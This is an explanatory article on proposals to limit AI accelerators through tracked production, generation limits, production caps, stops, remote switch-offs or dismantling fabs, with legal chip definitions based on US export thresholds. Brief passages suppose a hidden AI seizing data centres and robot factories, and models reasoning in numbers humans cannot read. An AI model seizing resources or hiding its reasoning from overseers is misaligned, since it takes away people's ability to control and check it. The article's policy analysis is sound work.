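# Limiting AI chips to a fixed generation and capping their global supply

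## AI accelerators and the case for limiting them

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the matrix arithmetic AI requires much faster than a general-purpose processor. Companies install hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres to train and run systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some people propose to limit this hardware by barring any accelerator better than a named generation (such as Google's TPU v5 of 2023), capping how many the world may make, or closing the factories.

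Supporters of these proposals fear that companies will build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, before anyone knows how to control it, and that it would then kill everyone. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, favours stopping all AI research and development, starting with the chips, because nobody knows how capable AI can become before it is dangerous. Others find the fear far-fetched, or expect limits on chips to do more harm than AI would.

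No limit on worldwide accelerator production is in force. Some governments restrict who may buy the best chips, but total output keeps rising. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months.

### What an accelerator does

Nearly all current AI systems use neural networks, programs that consist mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer converts the input into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer. Training repeats this over enormous amounts of text or images, adjusting the weights slightly each time. Both training a network and using it therefore consist mainly of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers.

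Engineers call one addition or multiplication in this work a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and rate chips by how many FLOP they can do per second (FLOP/s). By the standard method, multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers takes about two billion FLOP, even though the grids together hold only two million numbers, because each number takes part in a thousand multiplications. A chip that fetches a number once and reuses it therefore has a large advantage over one that goes back to memory every time.

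The central processing unit (CPU) in a laptop is the second sort of chip. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* explains that for every calculation, a CPU loads values from memory and writes the result back, although memory is slow compared with arithmetic. In return, a CPU can run any software. A graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed for drawing images, has thousands of small arithmetic units working at once. This makes it roughly ten times as fast as a CPU on a typical training job. Its ordinary arithmetic units still have to read their inputs from storage on the chip and write their results back there.

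Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is too specialised to run a word processor, but it avoids most of that traffic. Its designers wired thousands of multiply-and-add units directly to one another in a grid, known as a systolic array. The chip loads weights into the grid and then streams the data through. Each unit multiplies, adds its product to the running sum from its neighbour, and passes the sum on, so nothing goes back to memory until the total comes out at the far edge. In the fifth generation, each grid measures 128 by 128 units. The TPU v5p, the stronger of the two fifth-generation chips, performs around 460 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, according to *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

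This speed is wasted if data arrives too slowly. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right next to the processor.

Individual GPUs and TPUs have become very similar. In 2017 Nvidia, the leading GPU designer, began adding "Tensor Cores", units that multiply small matrices in a single operation, and it has enlarged them since. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a modern AI GPU as a set of matrix-multiplication cores attached to fast memory, which also describes a TPU. The wiring between chips still differs. A TPU has direct links only to its four or six nearest neighbours, which is cheap and lets Google join 8,960 v5p chips into one "pod". Nvidia's H100 GPUs connect all-to-all in groups of up to 256.

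A limit that named only one of the two types would thus miss half the market, so its drafters would do better to name features. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) used a mix of criteria to identify AI chips for their dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If a chip wasn't already on an existing list of AI hardware, they looked for low-precision number formats, dedicated matrix units, HBM or similarly fast memory, and a record of having trained a notable model. The memory criterion helps to separate data-centre chips from gaming graphics cards, which generally use cheaper, slower memory.

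### What changes from one generation to the next

A generation is a maker's label for a family of chips that share a basic design. Google is on its eighth generation of TPUs. A single generation can be broad, and Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts four new TPU systems in one year. A limit set at TPU v5 would now be three generations behind.

Smaller transistors, the switches that make up a circuit, explain only a small part of why newer chips are better. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke the gains down by cause in a set of slides, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024). Between 2012 and 2024, the speed at which a single Nvidia chip could run a trained model rose about 5,000-fold, and finer manufacturing contributed a factor of about 3.

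The largest factor, about 32, came from using less precise numbers. A computer can store a number in 32 bits or in as few as 4. Using fewer bits allows smaller circuits and means less data to move, and neural networks work surprisingly well despite the rounding. Another factor of 12.5 came from instructions that do more work at once. By Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its inputs uses about twenty times as much energy as the single 16-bit multiply-and-add it triggers. When one instruction triggers a whole small matrix multiplication, that overhead falls to less than a third of the energy used for the arithmetic. Larger chips gave another factor of 2, and so did a method for skipping zeros. Multiplied together, the factors come to 4,800.

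The headline figure overstates the hardware's progress because it compares 4-bit arithmetic in 2024 with 32-bit arithmetic in 2012. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, object to mixing formats in this way. They find that the 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, a pace that would compound to roughly 340-fold over twelve years. Memory size and bandwidth (the amount of data memory can deliver per second) doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, which would compound to about twelvefold over the same period.

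The links between chips also matter because a large model does not fit on one chip, and thousands of chips must keep exchanging partial results. Vahdat reports in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that for the TPU 8t, its newest training chip as of April 2026, Google doubled the bandwidth between chips and nearly tripled the computing power per pod.

A generation limit that froze only factory technology would leave open most of the ways chips have improved in the past. Some of these may be closing even without a treaty. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that designers can keep using fewer bits per number, and there is little room left below 4 bits. Dally was more optimistic, and expected another tenfold gain in efficiency from number formats, zero-skipping and more efficient data movement.

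### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its Blackwell GPUs, the generation that appeared in 2024, and sends the plans to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips on silicon wafers in factories called fabs. Machines there print the circuit onto the wafer layer by layer, by shining light through patterned masks. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The mask limits the size of a single piece of silicon, so Nvidia joins two pieces of about the maximum size to work as one GPU. Other companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In a step called advanced packaging, a factory then mounts the processor and memory side by side as a single unit. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, packaging and HBM were the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. The finished units go onto boards with CPUs that direct them,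 and the boards go into racks, which in one common version hold 72 GPUs each. The racks are installed in a data centre with its own heavy-duty power supply and cooling. The largest data centres take about two years to build.

### Why act on hardware

The case for governing AI through its chips starts from the number of chips that the most advanced systems need. Sastry, Heim and colleagues report in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the computing power used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. GPU performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by spending more and buying more chips. They had good reason to, because a model's error rate falls smoothly and predictably as training computation grows, a pattern described by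 scaling laws.

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers rose 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, with a factor of 1.6 coming from more chips and another 1.6 from better ones. In March 2025 the largest system had 200,000 chips and drew 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimates, the largest data centre had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. A generation limit would restrict the quality of chips, and a production cap would restrict their number. Both have contributed equally to growth, and a developer facing only a generation limit could keep growing by using more chips, while one facing only a production cap could do so by using better ones.

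Proponents then argue that chips are easier to control than anything else that goes into AI. The usual wording comes from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes. They described computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" compared with the other technical ingredients, data and algorithms.

A large training run is detectable because it needs tens of thousands of chips, usually in one place, with power lines and cooling to match. Chips hidden underground would still need electricity. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that powering 10,000 advanced chips with diesel generators in a mountain bunker would burn about a tanker truck of fuel every day. However, Sastry and colleagues point out that finding a data centre does not reveal what is running inside, since most data centres also do ordinary computing. Training spread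 over many smaller sites would also be harder to spot.

Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can unplug it or refuse a customer, and while one user occupies it, nobody else can use the same capacity. Ideas and code can't be withdrawn this way, since deleting a paper or program doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. TPUs used to be the easiest chips to track. *Ask a Techspert* (McHugh-Johnson, 2024) reported that they existed only in Google's data centres. Google now lets customers install them in their own data centres, so a regulator can no longer reach every TPU through a single company.

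"Quantifiable", the plainest of the three terms, means that inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and links, so a rule can refer to definite quantities. There is no comparable measure of a research team's talent.

Sastry and colleagues treat the supply chain as a fourth advantage. A handful of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and EUV lithography, and newcomers cannot easily join them because EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. *If Anyone Builds It* expects that replicating the whole chain would take even an advanced country more than ten years. It also calls halting production "simple", because governments would need to watch only a few key suppliers. Physically stopping a factory may be simple, but that doesn't show that the governments concerned would readily agree to it. The page presents its ideas as a first draft by people who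 are not experts in international law.

The argument is weaker for models that already exist. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less hardware than training it did. Sastry and colleagues estimate perhaps a few dozen chips, so limiting new accelerators would do little to contain a model that someone has copied or stolen. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability. Some narrow systems, for instance in military use, could be dangerous with very little computing power. If Anyone Builds It accepts the point about algorithms and takes it as a reason to hurry, since a limit that would work today may not work in a few years.

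Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are controllable, but they do not call for a global cap. They discuss many options, including an international chip registry, reporting duties for cloud companies and changing the overall pace of AI progress, and they disagree among themselves about which are desirable. They warn that careless controls could invade privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power in whoever allocates the chips. Their suggested safeguards include leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone and periodically reviewing which technologies the controls cover. A permanent limit at one chip generation would fit poorly with such reviews.

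## Choosing what to limit: new designs, production or existing chips

To limit AI hardware, governments could track every new chip to a known site, ban better designs, cap how many chips factories make, stop production, or dismantle the factories. The stronger measures are more burdensome at the start but take longer to undo, and much of the debate is about how to balance the two.

The idea predates the current AI boom. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, a 2012 essay with later updates, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked whether governments could hold back Moore's law, the long-running pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gwern was thinking mainly of brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain, which would need enormous computing power.

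Gwern argued that regulation could slow progress in chips because so few companies can make advanced ones. About twenty could use the 130-nanometre manufacturing process of the early 2000s, but only five could use the 20- to 22-nanometre processes of 2012. A new chip factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and could cost over $9 billion by 2012. If regulation drove production into smaller, scattered factories, Gwern argued, their chips would be so expensive that progress would still slow, as the regulators wanted. Gwern also argued that sixty years of steady progress didn't show that the trend was hard to stop, since nobody had seriously tried.

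Gwern expected that if all research ended, makers would cut costs somewhat further at existing factories before prices levelled off. If research continued but someone destroyed every fab, Gwern expected that engineers would know how to make better chips but could produce them only in small, expensive batches. The prediction about fabs still looks right, but the one about research holds only if chip design stops too, since most of the gains in Dally's figures came from design.

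Gwern did not argue that slowing chip progress was a good idea. Slowing it would raise the price of computing for poor countries, and slower economic growth causes deaths.

### Tracked production

The mildest option lets companies keep making and improving chips, while inspectors register each accelerator and track it to a known data centre. The restrictions then apply to how people use the chips.

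Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, designed such a scheme around a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to postpone superintelligence for decades if necessary. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could keep using existing models but could not do another training run of that size.

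Article VI of MIRI's draft treaty covers production. Monitoring would start at memory makers and fabs and continue through packaging, testing and server assembly. The same fabs also make smartphone chips, but inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large HBM and their matrix units. Members could buy chips from one another, and these sales would be approved by default, but nobody could sell chips to a country outside the treaty. Such a country could still rent computing power from data centres in member states, monitored by inspectors, unless members chose to stop that too. Access to chips is meant to give governments a reason to join.

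Manufacturing equipment is not approved by default. A fab can make chips for much longer than the few years that a chip is useful, and the drafters worried that a country might join, build up a chip industry with imported machines and then leave. If production could not be monitored or smuggling could not be prevented, their fallback would be to ban the production of all new AI chips. They would rather avoid that, because the chips have valuable uses besides developing more powerful AI.

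This scheme would barely change the number of chips in the world in its first year. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and inspectors would start working in data centres. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

That allowance is deliberately small. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take about eighteen days to reach the approval threshold and about five years to reach the banned level. The rule limits total computing power, so better chips don't raise the allowance. It would permit about 34 TPU v5p chips, and fewer chips of any newer, faster model.

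The weak point is that a major country could leave the agreement and still have data centres full of working chips and factories making more, but no inspectors.

The same weakness affects Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, recommended in *AI 2040* in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2040*, explains the rules for chips. The two governments would order designers and factories to ship only to licensed customers, and both would post auditors to check. They would trace existing chips through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, which the planners expect to account for 98.5% of them. These chips would then move to data centres open to the other side's auditors.

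The plan begins with a temporary shutdown. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare, so the first year would be awkward. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add at most about 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The agreement would later include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

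Plan A differs sharply from a freeze because the two countries would keep building chips rapidly. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates from the plan's figures that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. Regulators would hold back software instead. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project explains that new algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. If legitimate AI improves mainly through more hardware, a cheater with a small hidden stock of chips falls further behind every year.

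Forethought, a research organisation, objects that this would make a breakdown of the agreement much more dangerous. It is worried about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power would make this process about five times as fast. Forethought calculates that an explosion that would have taken a year without the plan would take about two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

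Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the planners see a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Individual authors give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening at all.

### A generation limit

A generation limit would stop chips from getting better. If governments allowed nothing faster than Google's TPU v5p, Google would have to stop making its three later generations. Nvidia would have to stop making even its H100, which came out a year before the v5p but is about twice as fast, and return to something like the A100 from 2020.

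The rule wouldn't affect better chips already in data centres, which would become the best that anyone could own. Their prices would probably rise during the first year, and companies that had bought early would have an advantage. Factories could keep making older designs at full capacity. To match the largest data centre of November 2026, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, a company would need more than three million v5p chips. The rule would allow this, though it would take more electricity, more space and a lot more wiring.

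Limits on chip production are easier to enforce than limits on development. Chip designers work on computers and could continue in secret, but they need a fab to make a design before they can test it. A government could therefore concentrate on what fabs make. It would be harder to remove designers' knowledge of the generations they have already finished.

The limit would be easy to reverse because a country that withdrew would still have its fabs, its engineers and the design files for chips several generations better than the permitted ones. It could probably start producing those chips within a year. Better software could also defeat the limit's purpose even if everyone obeyed it.

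Governments could instead freeze the manufacturing process, for instance by forbidding transistors below a certain size. This would be simpler to check, since compliance would depend on the machines in the fab and not on the details of each chip. But it would hold back phones, laptops and every other computer, a large side effect for a policy aimed at AI. The limit on AI would also be incomplete, because designers could still improve AI chips within the old process.

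### A production cap

A cap restricts how much hardware the world adds each year. If the cap is on the number of chips, makers will put as much computing power as they can into each one. A cap on total computing power makes a separate generation limit less important, because better chips use up the allowance faster.

Capping production at its current level would still allow the world's stock of AI chips to grow a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If that growth has been steady, the existing stock equals only roughly thirteen months of production at the current rate. Freezing production would therefore still nearly double the stock in the first year, compared with 2.5-fold growth without a cap. After five years, ignoring chips that wear out, the stock would be between five and six times its present size with the cap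 and about a hundred times without it.

Plan A also includes a loose cap. In *AI 2040*, computing power grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s, then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year after 2033. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* reprints criticism from Krier, of Google DeepMind, who complains that officials would be capping the world's computing power and creating artificial scarcity. The response denies that the aim is a central planner and says the deal would spread control among more companies and countries than at present.

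A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* proposed a much tighter cap in a variant called "Plan A*", which keeps most of Plan A but relies on restricting chips. Governments would expect software to keep improving, and would slow AI by allowing far fewer new data centres. The participant thought this could gain 15 to 30 years "in many" possible futures, but gave no calculation. Another participant ranked it among about five plans that could compete with Plan A.

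The AI Futures Project concedes in *Additional research for Plan A* that a version of the plan limiting computing power instead of algorithms would be "more enforceable", and lists it as worth working out in detail. This matters because Plan A requires regulators to judge which new software ideas are too dangerous to use, and counting chips takes much less judgement.

Hidden projects benefit most from a tight cap. Under Plan A, they would fall behind because everyone else would have far more chips. Under a tight cap, the gap would be smaller, and hidden projects could use the same published software as everyone else. A cap also leaves the factories intact, and their owners would make a great deal of money if it ended. A government that left the agreement could raise production as soon as it had enough parts and electricity.

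### A production stop

Campaigners for a hardware moratorium want to halt production and sale of all new accelerators for AI data centres. They would enforce the halt through export controls on EUV machines and agreements with the fabs.

Campaigners base part of their argument on AI models that anyone can download. These trail the best private models by a few months to a year and a half, so even if the leading companies work carefully on safety, others will have the same abilities without the precautions within that time. Campaigners also think governments could hide a data centre more easily than a chip factory, so they prefer to apply limits at the factory.

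Stopping chip production would do little to reduce danger in the near future. It would not shut down any AI services in the first year, and developers could still train new models on the chips they had. The stock of working chips would also shrink slowly at first. If each chip lasts five years and sales have grown at the rate Epoch AI estimates, about 60% of the world's current AI computing power is less than a year old. After three years without production, roughly five-sixths of the current total would still work, and most of what remained would fail in the fifth year. Real chips would not all fail at exactly five years, and owners would take more care of chips they couldn't replace.

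Forethought suggests a related alternative to Plan A: ban new computing power and fab construction, then let AI advance slowly through better software. If the agreement broke down, AI progress would accelerate less because fewer chips would exist. The main drawback is that software advances may produce AI that is harder to understand. With less hardware, developers may turn from very large models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language to smaller models that reason in numbers no human can read. Software also leaks to hidden projects more easily than chips do.

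Forethought is unsure which course is safer but recommends starting with the limit on hardware, because it is easier to reverse. Governments that had stopped building chips could start again if software proved hard to control, while those that had spent ten years building data centres would have to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world. This is a good argument for stopping early, although it assumes that a stop would be politically possible.

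Supporters of a moratorium talk about releasing chips gradually once developers can show that it is safe, but nobody has agreed on what developers would have to show. A production stop would still be quicker to reverse than its severity suggests, because the fabs would be idle but intact unless the companies let them decay or converted them to make other chips.

### Switching off existing chips

Limits on production do not affect chips already in use, so some proposals would let governments make existing chips unusable in an emergency. Plan A includes an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of the Chinese military, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips in each country's data centres would also stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted message from the other country.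 If either country caught the other cheating, it could withhold the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

Forethought doubts that either government would enforce the treaty by destroying the other's data centres. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but the United States would then destroy the Chinese ones, and both economies would suffer immediately. China might prefer to keep its chips and join the race. Fear of retaliation, which deters governments from nuclear attack, could here deter them from enforcing the treaty. They would also have very little time to decide, since a country with enough computing power might finish its intelligence explosion within days.

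Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more favourable. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes his view that a switch that shuts down everyone's chips is better than one that lets its owner shut down only its rivals' chips. Buterin doesn't know whether superintelligence is near, and suggests that people who disagree about this should agree in advance which events would justify a slowdown. His examples include an extreme pandemic and unemployment above 25%. People who think the danger is exaggerated could accept such an agreement because they don't expect these events to happen.

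Zvi, who blogs about AI, likes the idea in principle but asks who would make such an agreement and keep it. He points out that people have already pressed ahead after several events they once called obvious warning signs. Writing the triggers into a chip treaty would help a little, but governments would still argue about whether a particular disaster met the definition.

### Dismantling the factories

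The strongest option is to destroy the means of making AI chips, along with many or all of the existing chips. Supporters suggest that governments buy out the companies and offer a generous price to anyone who hands over an unregistered chip. Governments would also have to watch the industry's former experts so that nobody rebuilt it in secret. They could close the main factories and the largest data centres in the first year, but finding the remaining chips would take longer. Ordinary computers could stay in use, though supporters accept that the further back they push chip technology, the more of the economy they affect.

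A reader of *AI 2040* asked why it doesn't propose that the United States and China destroy the fabs, the EUV machines, the equipment for making EUV machines and a large share of the GPUs, and disperse the teams who know how to use them. The reader argued that if the two countries could agree on something as ambitious as Plan A, they could surely agree to this too. In the reader's view, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years even if everyone tried as hard as they could, so governments would have many years to revive the agreement if it failed.

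Eliminating the chip supply chain answers the planners' main objection to a shutdown. Besides Plan A, they describe a "Plan S", which would shut down AI development, and Zvi reports that they are sympathetic to it. They don't recommend it because they expect it to be hard to agree on and likely to break down, after which the race would resume. Without the supply chain, the race could not resume quickly.

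The reply, apparently from one of the authors, was that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make hidden projects more dangerous. A secret group with 100,000 GPUs would be insignificant beside the much larger legal data centres under Plan A, but might be the most powerful AI project anywhere in a world that had given up AI chips. By 2040 it could have made its software 10 or 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while diplomats were still arguing about how to restart development. The author had a model of such projects but did not think it settled the question.

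The reader was less worried, and argued that a government frightened enough to blow up its own EUV machines would probably not want to build a secret superintelligence. The reader put the chance of spies discovering one at over 70%, and expected other countries to then bomb it. Even an undetected AI would find it harder to take over a world with few computers and robots. Under Plan A, a secret AI could try to seize the huge data centres and robot factories that the plan had encouraged everyone to build.

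Another participant challenged the assumption that fear would keep governments from cheating. Each side might agree that a certain level of AI was too dangerous for the world and still gain an advantage by going slightly beyond it. If both became more frightened, they would agree on a lower limit and then be tempted to exceed that one. The reader answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would benefit from cheating.

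How long chips last could matter more than either side's view of human nature. The reader believed that most GPUs fail after about five years of use. If so, a secret project that started in 2030 would have no working chips by 2040 unless it had hidden many unused spares, which would be a serious problem for the author's scenario. But the hidden stock could be much larger than 100,000 GPUs. The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before accounting for the chance of detection. A group with that many could run a fraction of its chips at a time and save the rest.

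The reader also preferred dismantling because they distrusted regulators, whom Plan A asks to slow down software. The reader described a scenario in which an American agency of 200 people hears rumours of a new training method at an Indian company while also handling complaints about biased models and a data centre at sea that is harming fish. By the time officials understand the method, several other companies have copied it. The reader doubted that governments could slow software progress by more than half in this way, and trusted them much more to control physical objects such as fabs and GPUs.

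The disagreement is partly about the purpose of a long pause. The planners want to use AI systems at about the level of the best human experts to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Dismantling would take those systems away. The reader expected the world to become more peaceful and democratic over a century without them, as Europe has since 1926, and to be better prepared to try again. Nobody can test that prediction beforehand, and people who doubt it have less reason to give up the help of advanced AI. Dismantling has little downside, though, for anyone who thinks AI can't be trusted to make its successors safe.

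The table compares the options in their basic forms. A treaty could combine several of them, for instance by stopping production and moving existing chips to monitored sites.

| Option | Better designs | New production | Existing chips | What is left if the agreement fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked production | Allowed | Allowed, with every chip registered | Moved to monitored sites | A growing stock and working factories |
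| Generation limit | Banned above a set level | Unlimited below that level | Not limited | Working factories and finished designs for better chips |
| Production cap | Allowed, but use up more of a cap on computing power | Limited to a yearly amount | Not limited | A larger stock and working factories |
| Production stop | Can be drawn up but not made | Banned | Not limited, but wear out | Idle factories and an ageing stock |
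| Emergency switch-off | Allowed | Allowed until the switch-off | Unusable once a government acts | Chips, if nobody has destroyed them, and factories |
| Dismantling | Can be drawn up but not made | Impossible until someone rebuilds the industry | Many or all destroyed | Knowledge, scattered experts and any hidden chips |

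## Defining a chip generation in law

A treaty that banned every chip better than "Google's TPU v5" would be ambiguous, because Google has sold two different chips under that name. It released the v5e, a cheap, efficient chip, in August 2023 and announced the much more powerful v5p that December. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv5e* said the v5e had one TensorCore (a group of matrix units), while the full v5, which Google had not yet announced, had two. If governments had signed a treaty that autumn with "TPU v5" as the limit, Google could have brought out a chip more than twice as fast in December without breaking it.

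A higher number doesn't guarantee a faster chip either. AIwire (2023) noted that the TPU v5e performs 197 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, while the older v4 performs 275 trillion. Makers can also sell the same silicon under a new name. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, the TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t, and the 8i Max is two 8i chips in one package. Nvidia numbers its chips differently, so its engineers couldn't work out what they may build from a limit stated as a TPU generation.

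A legal limit therefore has to refer to properties that inspectors can measure. The table lists the main ones for the v5 chips and every later TPU, with three Nvidia chips for comparison. Most of the TPU figures come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* and from Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026). Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, for the fastest number format of each bit length. A dash marks a figure that is missing or does not apply.

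| Chip | Announced | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chips per pod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2023 | 197 | 393 | 788 | 16 | 800 | 256 |
| TPU v5p | December 2023 | 459 | 918 | – | 95 | 2,765 | 8,960 |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | May 2024 | 918 | 1,836 | – | 32 | 1,638 | 256 |
| TPU7x (Ironwood) | April 2025 | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | 192 | 7,380 | 9,216 |
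| TPU 8t | April 2026 | – | – | 12,600 | 216 | 6,528 | 9,600 |
| TPU 8i | April 2026 | – | – | 10,100 | 288 | 8,601 | 1,152 |
| TPU 8tx | November 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| TPU 8i Max | November 2026 | – | – | about 20,200 | – | about 17,200 | – |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 | 3,350 | – |
| Nvidia H200 | 2023 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 141 | 4,800 | – |
| Nvidia R200 | 2026 | – | – | 35,000 | 288 | 22,000 | – |

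People can disagree even about when a chip generation begins. In November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon", so the newest TPU that most customers could use was still the seventh-generation Ironwood.

### Scoring a chip by its speed

US export law rates any maker's chips by total processing performance, or TPP. This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and speed gained by skipping zeros does not count. If a chip can use several number lengths, its TPP is the highest result. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

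The v5e scores 197 × 16, or 3,152, and the v5p scores 459 × 16, or 7,344. The US threshold thus falls between two chips that Google calls v5.

Using shorter numbers gives the same scores. JAX's *TPU Hardware Reference* lists the v5e at 394 trillion operations with 8-bit numbers and 788 trillion with 4-bit numbers, and both score 3,152. Mah (2023), in *Google Launches TPU v5p AI Chip*, lists the v5p at 918 trillion operations with 8-bit numbers, which again scores 7,344.

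An inspector could also check these claims against the chips themselves. The v5e has four grids of 128 by 128 multiply-and-add units, and each unit does two operations per tick of the chip's clock. The chip therefore does 131,072 operations per tick and must run at 1.5 billion ticks a second (1.5 GHz) to reach 197 trillion operations a second. The v5p has eight such grids. XPU.pub gives its clock speed as 1.75 GHz, which yields the 459 trillion operations a second that Google advertises.

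A chip's score depends on its clock speed, which creates a loophole. If Google ran the v5p at 1.14 GHz, the chip would score just under 4,800, but its owner could later raise the speed again. The US definition uses the highest speed the maker claims in a manual or brochure. A production limit would be safer if it used the highest speed the silicon can sustain, or required makers to disable the surplus units permanently.

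### The performance-density test

A buyer could avoid a limit on speed per chip by using more, smaller chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security added a second test in 2023 to prevent this. The test measures performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960 but the same performance density.

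The strictest US controls cover data-centre chips with either a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covers chips with either a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

The density test probably puts the v5e back in the same category as the v5p. With a TPP of 3,152, the v5e has a density of at least 5.92 if its silicon measures 532 square millimetres or less. Google has not published the area, but it is very likely below 532, because a lithography machine can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure and the v5e has half as many TensorCores as the v5p. If the area were larger, the chip would still fall in the lower tier. A drafter who wanted to permit the v5e and ban the v5p couldn't just copy the American rule.

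Neither tier applies to a chip with a TPP below 1,600, however dense it is. Ten chips just under that threshold would together match one H100, though connecting them would take more wiring and waste some of their speed. At the H100's density, each would measure about 80 square millimetres, roughly the size of a phone processor.

### What speed and density leave out

Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. Bandwidth limits how fast a language model can produce text, because the model produces it in small pieces and the chip must read the model's weights again for each piece. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 GB at 8 bits per weight. An H100 can read that amount at most 48 times a second and an H200 69 times, so a single user could get answers considerably faster from the H200. When a chip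 serves many users at once, it can use each reading for all of them, and arithmetic speed matters more.

A limit on each chip would leave designers free to improve the links between chips. Google's v6e chip is twice as fast as its v5p, but Google connects only 256 v6e chips in a pod, compared with 8,960 v5p chips. A full v5p pod therefore has about 17 times the computing power of a full v6e pod. Gupta and Mugazambi also describe a network that links over 134,000 TPU 8t chips across pods, and software that can run one training job on more than a million.

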